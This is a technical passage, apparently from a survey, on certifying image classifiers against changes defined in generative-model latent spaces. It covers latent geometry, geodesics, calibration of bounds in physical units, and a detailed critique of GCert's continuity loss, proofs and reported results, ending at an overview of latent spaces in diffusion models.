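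Counting every angle equally requires different weights. At z, the rotation changes by 10 + 15z² degrees per latent unit. Weighting each short stretch of the segment by (10 + 15z²)/15 and adding up the weights from 0 to 0.77 gives 67%. Weighting angles by how often they occur in use would give another answer. For example, if 95% of the 7s that a postal scanner reads are turned by 10 degrees or less, the classifier passes for 95% of them. A probabilistic certificate needs to state which weighting it uses.

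A yes-or-no certificate is less sensitive to uneven latent distance. The segment from z = 0 to z = 0.77 contains the same images however quickly they change along it, so the unevenness can't change the verdict. It only makes it harder to know that 0.77 is the right endpoint.

### How fast the image changes at one point

In a real generator nobody has a formula like 10z + 5z³, but the rate of change at any point is easy to compute. Let d be a small step in latent space. The generator's Jacobian J is a table with one row for each pixel value and one column for each latent coordinate. Each entry gives the rate at which that pixel changes as that coordinate increases. For a small enough step,

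G(z + d) − G(z) ≈ Jd.

One common measure of the difference between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. By that measure, the step changes the image by about

√((Jd)ᵀ(Jd)) = √(dᵀJᵀJd).

For example, if an image has three pixels and a latent vector has two coordinates, the first coordinate might change the pixels at rates of 3, 4 and 0, and the second at rates of 0, 0 and 1. JᵀJ then has 25 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A step of 0.1 along the first coordinate changes the image by √(25 · 0.01) = 0.5, while the same step along the second changes it by 0.1. If JᵀJ varies smoothly from point to point, it is called a Riemannian metric, and it gives the lengths of small steps near each point.

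Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, argue for this metric because ordinary latent distances "lack physical units" and depend on details of the network. They tested it on small VAEs trained on handwritten digits. For each of three sets of three digits, they clustered the latent vectors with k-means, once using straight-line distance and once using distance under the metric. The F-measure, which scores agreement with the true labels, rose from 78% to 94% for the digits 0, 1 and 2, from 78% to 90% for 3, 4 and 7, and from 65% to 81% for 5, 6 and 9. Two latent vectors can be close in straight-line distance and still decode to different digits.

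Pixel differences are a poor match for what people notice, so a common replacement is LPIPS, a distance computed from the activations of a trained image network and meant to approximate human judgements of similarity. The formula stays the same, except that J describes how the activations change instead of the pixels.

### The length of a path

Adding up the local changes along a path gives its length in image terms. If the path is γ(t) for t from 0 to 1, and γ′(t) is its rate of movement through latent space, the length is

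∫₀¹ √(γ′(t)ᵀ JᵀJ γ′(t)) dt.

For the uneven 7, the path length in degrees is the integral of 10 + 15z² from 0 to 1, which is 15. Path length also shows reversals. If a head turns from 0 to 25 degrees, back to 5 and then on to 30, its path is 25 + 20 + 25 = 70 degrees long, although its ends differ by only 30. A path much longer than the difference between its ends is a reason to look at the images in the middle, though the extra length may also arise because a turning head can follow a curved route through pixel space.

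Perceptual path length, introduced with StyleGAN, turns this idea into a score for a whole generator. It is computed by drawing random pairs of latent vectors, picking a random point on the path between each pair, taking a tiny step along the path, and dividing the LPIPS distance between the images before and after the step by the square of the step size. A lower average means that images change more gently. Because the score averages over many random paths, it is a poor guide to one chosen direction from one particular face.

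A geodesic is the shortest path between two points under the metric. In a VAE trained on the digits 0 and 1, Arvanitidis and colleagues found that images along the straight latent line between two digits changed abruptly from one to the other, while images along the geodesic changed more smoothly. To keep paths out of regions without training data, they added the rate of change of the decoder's uncertainty about each pixel to the metric, so that entering such a region makes a path longer. This failed with an ordinary uncertainty network, whose estimates away from the data were sometimes high and sometimes low, so they replaced it with one whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

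The evidence conflicts on how much is lost by using straight lines in latent space. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) tested only VAEs, trained on CelebA faces and photographs of house numbers, and found "surprisingly little curvature", meaning that straight latent lines were close to geodesics. *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models* (2025) notes that the output of state-of-the-art image generators often changes abruptly during interpolation. The newer observation is probably more relevant to anyone using a recent generator. Even where a straight line is close to the shortest route, the image may change at an uneven rate along it. The uneven 7, for example, has only one possible route, but it turns at 10 degrees per unit at the start and 25 at the end.

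A geodesic also complicates verification, because ApproxLine follows straight latent segments. An author can mark points along the curve, join them with straight segments and verify each one. Computing a geodesic generally requires a smooth generator, but ApproxLine relies on ReLU units, which are not smooth at zero. One solution is to find the points with a smoothed copy of the generator and then verify the segments with the original.

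### A few directions do most of the work

In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, Wang and Ponce (2021) computed the LPIPS version of the metric for a range of GANs, including PGGAN, BigGAN and two versions of StyleGAN. At each latent point, the metric's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue measures the squared rate at which the image changes along its direction. The eigenvalues spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude. With a span of six orders, the image changes about 1,000 times as fast along the fastest direction as along the slowest.

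In BigGAN, the fastest directions changed the head's orientation, distance and size, while slower ones changed the background, shading or fine details. In the face generators, the fast directions included head orientation, sex and age. Two sets with a radius of 0.5 along different directions may therefore differ greatly in visible size.

Trying a few random directions will not reveal this. A random direction is a mixture of all the eigenvectors, so its rate of change is an average of their rates. Wang and Ponce prove that, for n latent dimensions, the variance of this rate across random directions is 2/(n + 2) times the variance among the eigenvalues. In BigGAN's 256 dimensions the factor is 2/258, so the standard deviation is about 11 times smaller than that of the eigenvalues. They call this an "illusion of isotropy" because every direction looks about equally fast.

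Many latent directions hardly change the image. A pose direction mixed with one of these still changes the pose, but by less per unit step. If a unit vector has a component of 0.6 along a pure pose direction and 0.8 along a direction that does nothing visible, it takes a step of 1.67 units to produce the turn that the pure pose direction produces in 1. Wang and Ponce suggest that the purest direction for an attribute is the one that produces the change in the shortest step.

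Two directions can also be far apart in angle and still make the same change. This may explain why the age direction in StyleGAN added glasses even though it was almost at right angles to the glasses direction. The two could have shared a small component that quickly adds glasses, while their larger components, which change the image slowly, pointed in different directions.

A limit measured from one starting image may not suit another. Wang and Ponce compared the metric at many positions by correlating the rates of change on a logarithmic scale. The average correlation was 0.934 in BigGAN, 0.87 to 0.89 in StyleGAN's W space and 0.64 to 0.73 in its Z space. So directions along which the image changes quickly at one point tend to do the same elsewhere, though less reliably in Z. But a correlation over so many orders of magnitude would barely change if a rate doubled, and that doubling would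 turn a 10-degree specification into a 20-degree one.

### Why a ball is hard to size

Attributes vary over very different ranges inside a latent ball of radius r. Moving a distance r along an eigenvector changes the image by about r times the square root of its eigenvalue, so the encoded set is long in a few directions and very thin in the others.

Random samples from the ball understate these ranges. Suppose a latent space has 256 dimensions, one of them turns the head by 10 degrees per unit, and the ball has a radius of 2. The ball then contains turns of up to 20 degrees either way. But in high dimensions almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, and a random point there typically has only about 1/16 of its length along any one coordinate. A typical sample therefore turns the head by about 1.25 degrees, and fewer than one in 10,000 turns it by more than 5. Someone writing a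 specification could inspect hundreds of sampled images, conclude that the head's angle barely varies within the ball, and then receive a counterexample at 18 degrees.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* measured how much a generated image changes under latent noise. It used a StyleGAN trained on photographs of 200 bird species, with 15 yes-or-no attributes, and a BigGAN for RIVAL-10, a set of ten broad classes with 18 attributes. For each amount of noise, it counted how many attributes changed, according to classifiers that read the generator's internal features, and how often an ordinary image classifier changed its prediction.

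| Noise setting | Bird attributes changed, of 15 | Bird answers changed | RIVAL-10 attributes changed, of 18 | RIVAL-10 answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 27.1% | 0.32 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 42.2% | 0.67 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 2.14 | 74.6% | 2.11 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3.15 | 86.3% | 4.09 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 4.10 | 92.6% | 8.36 | 0.02% |

At a setting of 0.3, about two attributes change in both generators, yet three-quarters of the classifier's predictions change on the birds and none change on RIVAL-10. A changed prediction is not necessarily a mistake, because the study uses the prediction on the original image as the reference, and a bird that has lost two of its markings may now be a different species. The rate of changed predictions also depends on how finely the classes are divided. When the researchers added five classes similar to the original ten, the rate on RIVAL-10 at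 0.8 rose from 0.02% to 12.8%.

The size of these sets is also unclear. The study defines the noise setting as a limit on the total length of the noise vector, but its other results contradict this. In its smoothing experiments, it added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each latent number. If the vector has 512 numbers, as StyleGAN's usually does, that noise has a total length of about 0.23. The bird classifier's majority vote still matched its original answer on 96.2% of images, and the average certified radius was close to the largest that 1,000 noise samples allow. Noise with a total length of 0.05 should have had even less effect, but the 0.05 setting changed 27.1% of the answers. The results fit together much better if 0.05 is the size of the noise on each latent number, which makes its total length about 1.1.

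How much variation the certificate covers depends on whether the noise settings in the table are total lengths or sizes per number. On RIVAL-10, the study certified an average radius of 0.74, measured as total length. If the settings are also total lengths, seven or eight of the 18 attributes typically change at that distance. If they are sizes per number, 0.74 spread over 128 numbers (the usual length of BigGAN's noise vector) is about 0.07 on each, and fewer than one attribute changes on average. The certificate also covers the worst points in the ball, so some of its images may differ more than this average suggests.

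The certified radius mainly reflects the noise level the researchers chose. They smoothed the RIVAL-10 classifier with noise of 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 per number and certified average radii of 0.0246, 0.1232, 0.2463 and 0.7376, each about 2.46 times the noise. Nearly every noisy sample must have received the same answer, so the noise level and the number of samples limited the radius, and the classifier's real limit could be much larger.

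### Straight lines through an empty middle

Most generators are trained on latent vectors drawn from a standard Gaussian, and in high dimensions these vectors have nearly the same length. The squared length of a vector of n independent standard Gaussian numbers averages n, so for n = 512 the length is about 22.6, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The vectors lie near a thin spherical shell, and training includes almost none from the space it encloses.

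A straight line between two points on the shell passes inside it. The line's depth depends on the angle between the two latent vectors, as the table shows for 512 dimensions.

| Angle between the ends | Length of the midpoint | Shortfall from 22.6, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30° | 21.9 | 1.1 |
| 60° | 19.6 | 4.3 |
| 90° | 16.0 | 9.4 |

Two independent random latent vectors are almost exactly 90 degrees apart. A random draw has a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance of being as short as their midpoint, so the generator is extrapolating there. Paths between two similar photographs are usually safer because their latent vectors tend to be closer together.

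The usual remedy is spherical interpolation, which follows an arc of the shell:

γ(t) = [sin((1 − t)θ)·a + sin(tθ)·b] / sin θ,

where a and b are the ends and θ is the angle between them. If a and b have equal lengths, every point on the arc has that length too. For verification, the arc can again become a chain of straight segments. Ten segments across a 90-degree arc never fall more than 0.1 below the shell.

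A latent vector can lie near the shell and still be unusual. A step of 10 units at right angles to a vector of length 22.6 gives a length of 24.7, only about 3 standard deviations above the typical length. But the coordinate along the step is 10, and a standard Gaussian almost never produces a value beyond 5. An author should check both the vector's length and its coordinate along the chosen direction.

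### Four routes between the same two pictures

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, compared straight lines with three kinds of geodesic in StyleGAN2. They wanted to explain a classifier by finding the smallest meaningful change to an image that changes the classifier's output, which requires a path of plausible images from one class to another.

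They represent a path by a list of latent points, hold the two ends fixed, and move the points between them to minimise the sum of the squared changes from each image to the next. Squaring also favours steps of equal size. If the uneven 7 turns by 15 degrees in two steps, a middle point at z = 0.5 gives steps of 5.625 and 9.375 degrees, whose squares sum to 119.5, while two steps of 7.5 degrees give 112.5. The minimisation therefore moves the middle point to z = 0.63, where the rotation is 7.5 degrees.

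The four routes differ in how they measure change. On example images of animals and faces, Zaher and colleagues report the following.

- The straight line in latent space produced warped shapes and animals of no clear species.
- Minimising pixel differences produced blends of both ends. This is unsurprising, since the shortest route between two images in pixel space is the double exposure, and the method looks for the closest thing to it that the generator can draw.
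- Using features from a standard ResNet-50 image classifier kept the content more coherent, but the images still faded and changed lighting along the way.
- Using features from a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes gave smooth paths.

They then measured the average step between neighbouring images on StyleGAN2 paths between animal faces. The robust version of LPIPS in the table uses a network trained to resist adversarial changes.

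| Path between the same two images | Average LPIPS step | Average robust LPIPS step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| straight latent line | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| spherical interpolation | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| robust geodesic | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The geodesic's advantage under robust LPIPS is partly expected, because the method minimises a very similar quantity. Standard LPIPS is a fairer test, and the geodesic's steps are still seven times smaller under it than the straight line's. But the straight-line steps are oddly large. In the main results for the same generator and kind of images, the method's start and end images were only 0.24 apart on average, less than half the average straight-line step. The straight path would have to make large detours throughout to produce this, so the ranking of the paths is probably more reliable than the size of the gap between them.

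Spherical interpolation brought only a small improvement under standard LPIPS, probably because StyleGAN2's standard code rescales every z to the same length before using it. The straight line and the arc therefore pass through the same images at different rates, so any strange images in the middle cannot come from leaving the shell.

A smoother path is useful for a specification, but it still includes every difference between the two photographs, as a straight path does. The path also depends on the generator and on a feature network trained on ImageNet, and Zaher and colleagues warn that the metric becomes less trustworthy for images far from those the network was trained on. Computing one path of ten steps at 512 × 512 pixels took 3.4 minutes on an H100, a data-centre graphics card, and 20 steps took 7.2 minutes. At ten steps, computing one path for each of 300 photographs would take 17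 hours before verification started.

### Stating the bound in degrees or lux

Path length in LPIPS measures how much the whole image changes, but not how much of that change is rotation. An author who wants "up to 10 degrees" needs to measure the angle along the chosen direction and use the resulting curve to set the latent limit. This requires only a generator and a way to measure the attribute.

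1. Decode images at evenly spaced latent points, starting from the image in the specification and going past the intended limit.
2. Measure the attribute in each image, preferably with an estimator that had no part in finding the direction, or with human raters.
3. Plot the measurements against latent distance and check that they rise steadily. Where the curve falls or jumps, decode more points and look at the images.
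4. Find the latent distance at which the curve reaches the intended limit, adding a margin for measurement error.
5. State the bound in physical units, and report the latent limit, the estimator and its error alongside it.

For the uneven 7, measuring at z = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 gives 0, 2.6, 5.6, 9.6 and 15 degrees. A straight line between the last two measurements puts 10 degrees at z = 0.768, while the true value is 0.771. Ending the set at 0.768 would leave out rotations between 9.95 and 10 degrees, so the author should round up, for example to 0.78, and accept an excess of 0.2 degrees.

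Errors in the estimator matter more. If it can be wrong by 1 degree either way, the author has to extend the set until the estimator reads 11 degrees, at z = 0.82, to be sure of covering 10. The true rotation there is between 10 and 12 degrees. A certificate for z from 0 to 0.82 then covers every rotation from 0 to 10 degrees, provided that the curve has no gaps and nothing else changes. If the verifier finds a failure only near z = 0.82, the classifier may still be correct on every intended image, and the author needs a better estimator to find out.

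Each starting image in a test set needs its own calibration, which takes only a few dozen decoded images. Suppose the direction turns a second person's head by 10z degrees, without the cubic term. The limit of 0.78 found for the first image would then turn this person's head only 7.8 degrees, and the certificate would omit the rest of the intended range. The same calibration curve also gives the points at which to divide a path into one-degree parts, as suggested for detecting reversals in a turning head.

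Lighting is harder to calibrate than pose. An estimator of brightness in lux has to be trained on photographs paired with light-meter readings, and automatic exposure can make a dim room and a bright one look much alike. The relation between lux and pixel brightness is clearer when exposure is fixed. Without light-meter readings, a specification can still limit average pixel brightness, which is less useful but means the same thing for every image.

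A ball has no single curve to invert, but an author can report the range of each attribute inside it. An optimiser can search the ball for the images with the largest and smallest estimated angle, then do the same for other attributes such as brightness and age. The search may miss the extremes, so the true range may be wider than the one reported. A reader still learns far more from "includes turns of 20 degrees and apparent ages from 25 to 60" than from "radius 2", and the author may choose a smaller set after seeing the ranges. Retraining the generator with a loss that evens out its geometry can make latent distances easier to interpret, and pairs of real images can help to choose a radius. With either method, the author still has to measure the attribute before putting a physical unit on the certificate.

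## Retraining the generator so that its directions behave

Calibration measures what each latent step does and leaves the generator as it is. GCert, a tool by Yuan, Wang and Su, instead retrains the generator so that its latent steps behave better. It comes from *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, the 2023 paper that objects to interpolated paths, and it describes a change to an image G(z) as a move along one latent direction:

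x′ = G(z + δ·s).

Here s is a unit vector that stands for one kind of change, such as closing the eyes, and δ is the amount of change. A verifier checks every point on the segment from z to z + δ_max·s, where δ_max is the largest amount the author wants to cover.

Yuan and colleagues require independence, meaning that moving along s changes only the attribute s stands for, and continuity, meaning that the attribute changes gradually. If the far end of the segment shows a digit rotated by 30 degrees, the segment should decode to every rotation within 30 degrees and nothing else. Together, the two requirements mean that the encoded set equals the intended set. Most authors assume this equality or check it on some pictures, but Yuan and colleagues tried to prove it.

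### Finding directions at one image

GCert retrains the generator only for continuity. For independence, it computes the matrix JᵀJ at the image's latent point z. This matrix gives the rate at which the image changes along any latent direction.

1. Split JᵀJ into R + E, where R is a matrix of low rank r, meaning that it describes change along only r independent directions, and E holds the small changes left over, which count as noise.
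2. Apply a singular value decomposition to R. This gives a set of perpendicular unit vectors, ordered by how fast the image changes along them.
3. Keep the first r vectors as directions of change, and treat the others as directions that leave the image alone.

For a StyleGAN trained on 256 × 256 pixel images of celebrity faces, r was about 35. The code in *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper* returns these directions as a numbered list, so someone has to look at images decoded along direction 7, for example, and judge whether to call it "smile". GCert repeats the calculation for each image, so direction 7 may mean something else for the next face.

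Some changes should affect only part of an image. To edit only the eyes, GCert computes one Jacobian for the pixels in a region around the eyes and another for the rest of the image. It then projects the directions that change the eyes onto the space of directions that leave the rest of the image unchanged.

Suppose there are three latent coordinates and two pixels, one in the eyes and one in the hair. The eye pixel changes at rates 8, 6 and 0 along the three coordinates, and the hair pixel at rates 0, 5 and 0. The direction that changes the eyes fastest is (0.8, 0.6, 0), but it also changes the hair. The hair stays the same along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the projection keeps the first and third components and gives (0.8, 0, 0). Rescaled to unit length, this becomes (1, 0, 0), which changes the eye pixel at a rate of 8 and does not change the hair pixel.

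In the code, the region is a rectangle of pixels at a fixed position, which suits photographs where the eyes are always in the same place. For 256 × 256 faces, the eye region is 20 pixels high and 115 wide. The projection protects only the area outside this rectangle. Several things may change together inside it, and the "eye" changes in the face experiments included both closing the eyes and adding glasses.

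### Perpendicular directions can still mix attributes

At z, any two directions from the decomposition change the pixels in perpendicular ways. Attributes that people name often change the same pixels. When they do, no such pair of directions can separate them.

Suppose a generator's first coordinate only rotates a 7 and its second only thickens the stroke. Consider two pixels at the edge of the stroke. Rotation changes them at rates 1 and 0, and thickening changes them at rates 1 and 1. JᵀJ then has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and its perpendicular eigenvectors are about (0.53, 0.85) and (0.85, −0.53). Both directions change rotation and thickness together, so the method meant to make the directions independent has mixed two factors that the generator already separated.

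A direction that changes only one property at z may change others farther along. In the toy generator whose stroke thickens with the square of the rotation, the analysis would correctly find that the z₁ axis changes only rotation at an upright 7. But GCert follows that direction in a straight line without recomputing it, so the stroke thickens as the digit turns.

### A bound on how fast images change

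Yuan and colleagues define continuity with a two-sided bound. For any two latent points z and z′,

(1/C)·d(z, z′) ≤ D(G(z), G(z′)) ≤ C·d(z, z′),

where d is the straight-line latent distance, D is the difference in meaning between two images, and C is a constant. They call D an implicit metric and give no formula for it.

The right-hand side limits how fast the image can change. If D is pixel distance, every generator built from ReLU units satisfies this limit for some C, so the value of C matters a great deal, but the definition requires only that some C exists. Even with C = 2, the image may change four times as fast in one place as in another, so an author would still need to calibrate each segment.

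The left-hand side of the bound requires different latent points to give different images. This conflicts with the method for independence, which finds directions that leave the whole image unchanged. Two points along such a direction decode to the same image, so D is 0 although d is not. The bound may still hold along particular segments, but it cannot hold over the whole latent space while such directions exist.

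### The sign in the training loss

To make the generator continuous, Yuan and colleagues add a penalty to its usual training loss. Each training step draws two random latent points, z₀ and z_T, and a random fraction λ between 0 and 1. It decodes the point z_λ that lies a fraction λ of the way from z₀ to z_T and computes

‖λG(z_T) − G(z_λ) − (1 − λ)G(z₀)‖.

The paper explains that this keeps the image at z_λ close to the image at whichever end is nearer. But the last minus sign does not fit that explanation. When λ = 0, z_λ is z₀ itself, and the penalty becomes ‖−2G(z₀)‖, which is zero only if every pixel value is zero. The explanation requires

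‖λG(z_T) + (1 − λ)G(z₀) − G(z_λ)‖.

The minus sign appears in the published equation and in the algorithm below it, and *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper* has the same sign in its code, so this may be more than a misprint. Write m for the image G(z_λ) and p for λG(z_T) − (1 − λ)G(z₀). The code penalises the average of (p − m)² over all pixels. Both ends come from the same distribution, so training is equally likely to draw them in the opposite order, with 1 − λ in place of λ. That draw has the same image m in between, but p becomes −p. The average of the two penalties is

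½[(p − m)² + (−p − m)²] = p² + m².

The product of p and m cancels, and it was the only term that connected the image in between to the two ends. The remaining terms push pixel values towards zero and make the two random images more alike. This might slow the generator's changes somewhat by reducing its variety, but it doesn't pull neighbouring images together as the paper describes. If Yuan and colleagues ran their experiments with this code, the good behaviour of their generators probably came from something else, but they may have trained with a corrected version.

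The corrected penalty has a different problem. It is smallest when the image at z_λ is exactly the pixel blend of the two end images, the same double exposure that made pixel-space paths useless. The ordinary training loss counteracts this because the discriminator learns to reject double exposures. But in high dimensions, the points between two random draws lie where training samples almost never fall, so the discriminator has little influence there. Certified segments are usually safer because they start at a real image's latent point and may stay close to it.

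If D is pixel distance, a fade from one image to another also satisfies the two-sided bound, because each step changes the image by an amount exactly proportional to the step's length. So a generator that faded an upright 7 into a 7 at 30 degrees would count as continuous, even though it never drew a 7 at 15 degrees.

This undermines a claim Yuan and colleagues make in their conference slides, where they advise adding images rotated by 30 degrees to the training data and describe the angles in between as unnecessary "due to continuity". The bound alone does not produce those angles. They do report experiments where the generator drew intermediate images that its training data lacked. This is good evidence about those generators, but it doesn't show that another generator satisfying the same bound would do so.

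### The proofs of soundness and completeness

Yuan and colleagues call a segment sound if it contains all of the changed images and complete if it contains only those images. They show that the whole certification is sound if both the segment and the verifier are sound, and that the same holds for completeness. However, their arguments that the segment itself has these properties are not convincing.

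To prove soundness, they argue that if the segment missed a changed image, two different latent points would have to decode to the same picture, which the left-hand side of the bound forbids. This does not follow, because the missing image may lie elsewhere in the latent space, or the generator may be unable to produce it. The toy direction u = (0.8, 0.6), which rotates a 7 while thickening its stroke, is a counterexample. Every point along u gives a different picture and the picture changes steadily, so the bound holds, but the segment does not include a 7 rotated by 9 degrees with a 2-pixel stroke.

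The argument for completeness is that an unwanted image could appear on the segment only through a jump, where the images of two nearby points differ by more than C times the latent distance between them. This argument is incomplete because a path can also reach an unwanted image gradually.

Whether the bound rules out an overshoot depends on whether anything besides the rotation changes. Suppose a segment of length 1 should rotate a 7 from 0 to 30 degrees, but the digit turns steadily to 90 degrees by t = 0.6 and then back to 30 by t = 1. The digit is at 30 degrees at both t = 0.2 and t = 1. If nothing else changes, these two latent points give the same image, which violates the left-hand side of the bound.

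Suppose the stroke also thickens by one pixel between the start and the end. We count 40 degrees of rotation the same as one pixel of thickness and combine the two differences with Pythagoras' theorem. Any two points on the segment then differ by at least their latent distance, because of the thickness alone, and by at most 3.9 times that distance. The bound holds with C = 4, even though the path goes 60 degrees past its intended limit. The proof of completeness therefore needs independence along the whole segment, but the Jacobian at z can establish it only at the start.

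On another reading, the claims are correct but much weaker. The paper formally defines a change as x′ = G(z + δ·s), so the changed images are exactly those the generator produces along the segment. GCert's certificate is then exact for the encoded set, which is useful, but it doesn't prove that the encoded set equals the intended set. Yuan and colleagues accept part of this limit. They say that GCert cannot certify a change that was absent from the generator's training data, and they advise users to fine-tune the generator on images of it. By their account, a few dozen images are enough to add one kind of change.

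### What the checks could detect

Yuan and colleagues tested both requirements on rotation, translation, scaling and shearing, which have formulas. They measured the position, size and angle of each object's smallest enclosing rectangle.

To test independence, they changed one property and checked that the others stayed the same. Shearing alters both the size and the angle of the rectangle, so they could not test it against rotation or scaling. The other four pairs passed, but the paper gives only tick marks, not how much each property drifted. The rectangle also captures little about what is inside it, so a path that gradually turned a 3 into an 8 while moving it across the picture could pass.

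To test continuity, they checked that images decoded between two ends stayed within the difference between them, at two sizes for each kind of change: 30 and 10 degrees for rotation, 10 and 4 pixels for translation, 50% and 20% for scaling, and two amounts of shear. Every check passed, but a double exposure would also have passed the translation check. If a digit fades out in one place while it fades in 10 pixels to the right, the rectangle around both copies is centred 5 pixels along, within the allowed range. The checks also used segments between the latent points of two images, and these segments need not follow the directions that GCert computes from the Jacobian.

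There was no ground truth for facial expressions, hair, weather and artistic styles, so the only evidence is example pictures. An author most needs a generator for these changes, since the four geometric ones have formulas.

### Rain, fog and artistic styles

For weather and style, Yuan and colleagues train separate CycleGANs instead of using the Jacobian. They train each one on two collections of images, such as sunny and rainy driving scenes. One generator turns sunny images into rainy ones, and the other does the reverse. The collections need not show the same scenes, because training requires only that an image turned rainy and then sunny again comes back as it was. Each generator also takes a strength between 0 and 1 as an input. The specification fixes the photograph and varies only the strength, so the certified segment is an interval of strengths.

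The generators' changes may not be independent, although Yuan and colleagues consider independence automatic here because each generator makes only one kind of change. A CycleGAN learns whatever distinguishes its two collections of images, so if the rainy photographs come mostly from winter afternoons, the generator will probably darken the scene as well.

*Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper* shows that the weather images came from a software package that adds simulated rain or fog to photographs. The same roads can appear with and without fog, so accidental differences between the images are less likely. However, a certificate covers only fog as the package simulates it. It does not cover water on the lens or reflections on the road unless the package simulates them.

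The continuity penalty applies to the strength input, and in its corrected form it pulls an image at half strength towards an even blend of the clear and the fully changed scene. This is reasonable for fog, since thin fog looks roughly like a clear view mixed with grey. The blend suits rain less well, because light rain has fewer streaks, while a blend has the same streaks at half the brightness. Where a blend is good enough, an author could write it as a formula and attach it to the classifier as a layer, and would not need a generator for strengths between 0 and 1.

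### Certification results

To certify an image, GCert finds the image's latent point z, chooses a direction and a limit, and passes the resulting segment through the generator and the network under test. It can use existing verifiers for the last step. An exact result requires every layer to be piecewise linear, so Yuan and colleagues replaced the generator's smooth last layer with a clipping function made of two ReLU units.

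They first compared GCert with DeepG, a tool that computes a range for each pixel over all rotations or translations of an image. On 100 MNIST digits with rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, GCert's ranges had an average width of 0.075, against 0.120 for DeepG, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. For translations of up to 4 pixels, the widths were 0.087 and 0.144. GCert's ranges are about 40% narrower, though the paper's introduction calls them around 60% tighter, apparently because it measures the gap relative to GCert's smaller width.

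Narrower ranges are an improvement only if they still contain every correctly rotated digit. DeepG's ranges do by construction. GCert's ranges contain every image its generator produces, but a generator that omitted some rotations would also tend to give narrower ranges. An easy check would have been to rotate the 100 digits with the formula and count the pixels that fell outside GCert's ranges.

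The exact certificates cover four MNIST classifiers, again on 100 test digits. The table gives the largest change, on average, within which each classifier's answer provably stayed the same.

| Classifier | Rotation | Translation | Scaling | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 fully connected layers | 41.1° | 6.5 pixels | 32% | 0.98 s |
| 2 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 52.9° | 7.6 pixels | 39% | 1.76 s |
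| 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 72.3° | 9.1 pixels | 44% | 3.86 s |
| the same, trained on altered digits too | 90.0° | 9.3 pixels | 51% | 3.85 s |

The ranking is plausible, since convolutional layers and training on rotated digits should both help. The 90.0 is probably a ceiling in the experiment, because 100 different digits are unlikely to average exactly that. The verifier works in latent distance, so the figures in degrees and pixels depend on a conversion, and any unevenness in the generator affects them.

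For faces, Yuan and colleagues tested a network that predicts whether two photographs show the same person. They used GenProve to bound the share of a segment on which the network gives the same answer. They took 100 pairs from CelebA at 64 × 64 pixels and changed one photograph in each pair.

| Change | Share with the same answer |
| --- | --- |
| Orientation of the face | 97.6% to 100% |
| Hair colour | 95.0% to 98.1% |
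| Size of the nose | 90.3% to 95.2% |
| Eyes closed or glasses added | 60.3% to 69.7% |

They conclude that the network depends heavily on the eyes and hardly at all on orientation. But the result has no scale in degrees, so the orientation finding may only mean that the heads turned slightly along those segments. The edit to the eyes may also have made the face look like someone else, in which case the network would be right to change its answer.

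The driving experiment tested a network that chooses a steering angle from 256 × 128 images. On 500 images with rain, the verifier proved that the network kept its decision for 97.5% at strength 0.2, 80.3% at 0.5 and 70.9% at 0.8. With fog, the figures were 96.2%, 75.2% and 61.7%. This verifier uses loose bounds, so the network may have kept its decision on some of the images where the proof failed. The strengths have no physical unit, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.8 means visibility of 50 metres or 500.

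In a last experiment, they compared all kinds of change on a larger face-recognition network, a ResNet, matching the changes by the average difference among the pixels that changed. Geometric changes rarely altered the network's answers, while styles, weather and local edits such as closed eyes did so much more often. This ranking is affected by the matching method, which treats an edit to a few pixels around the eyes as equal to a new colour scheme for the whole picture if each altered pixel changes by the same amount.

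### Work since 2023

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a reply to GCert's proofs or independently rerun its tests. Other researchers have kept using generators in specifications, but they generally make more modest claims about them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the guarantee's dependence on the quality of the generator as an obvious limitation. When verification fails, it recommends examining the counterexample to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. If it is the generator, the counterexample can show where it needs more training data. The work also proposes a verification method for generators with smooth activation functions, so GCert would no longer need to replace the last layer.

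The attribute counts in *Interpretable but Fragile?* give some idea of how far a generator is from independence, but they include classifier errors as well as real changes in the images.

The conditional-GAN benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe comes closer to proving continuity. Each specification restricts the requested distance to a small range, and the verifier must show that the distance judged from the image stays within a slightly larger range with the same centre. If the generator drew a car at 60 metres for some requests between 19 and 21 metres, the proof would fail, provided that the judging network detected the error. Verifying such small ranges across a whole interval would rule out overshoots and large reversals at every point, whereas the GCert checks examined only a sample.

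## Directions in diffusion models

The generators in the proofs so far turn one latent vector into an image in a single pass. Diffusion models, which now produce many of the best images, need many denoising steps. In Stable Diffusion, a widely studied open model, these steps run on a compressed code of the image. At each step, often 50 in total, a network called a U-Net estimates the noise in the code so that a cleaner version can be passed on. A text encoder, CLIP, converts the prompt into numbers that guide every step, and a decoder turns the final code into an image.

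"The latent space" of such a model could therefore mean several things. Each choice gives a different generator G from the same model, which takes the chosen numbers as its input z and holds everything else fixed.

### Four places for a latent set

The table lists the main candidates, with their sizes in Stable Diffusion 1.5 at its usual resolution of 512 × 512 pixels.

| Where z lies | Size | Finding a direction | Effect of moving along it |
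| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting noise | 16,384 numbers | search, or the Jacobian | layout and content can change together |
| Final image code | 16,384 numbers | linear fit to labelled codes | mostly local changes in colour and texture |
| Bottleneck of the U-Net | 81,920 numbers per step | train a shift to match a text description | often a change people can name, such as a smile |
| Text embedding | 59,136 numbers | subtract the embeddings of two prompts | whatever the model associates with the words |

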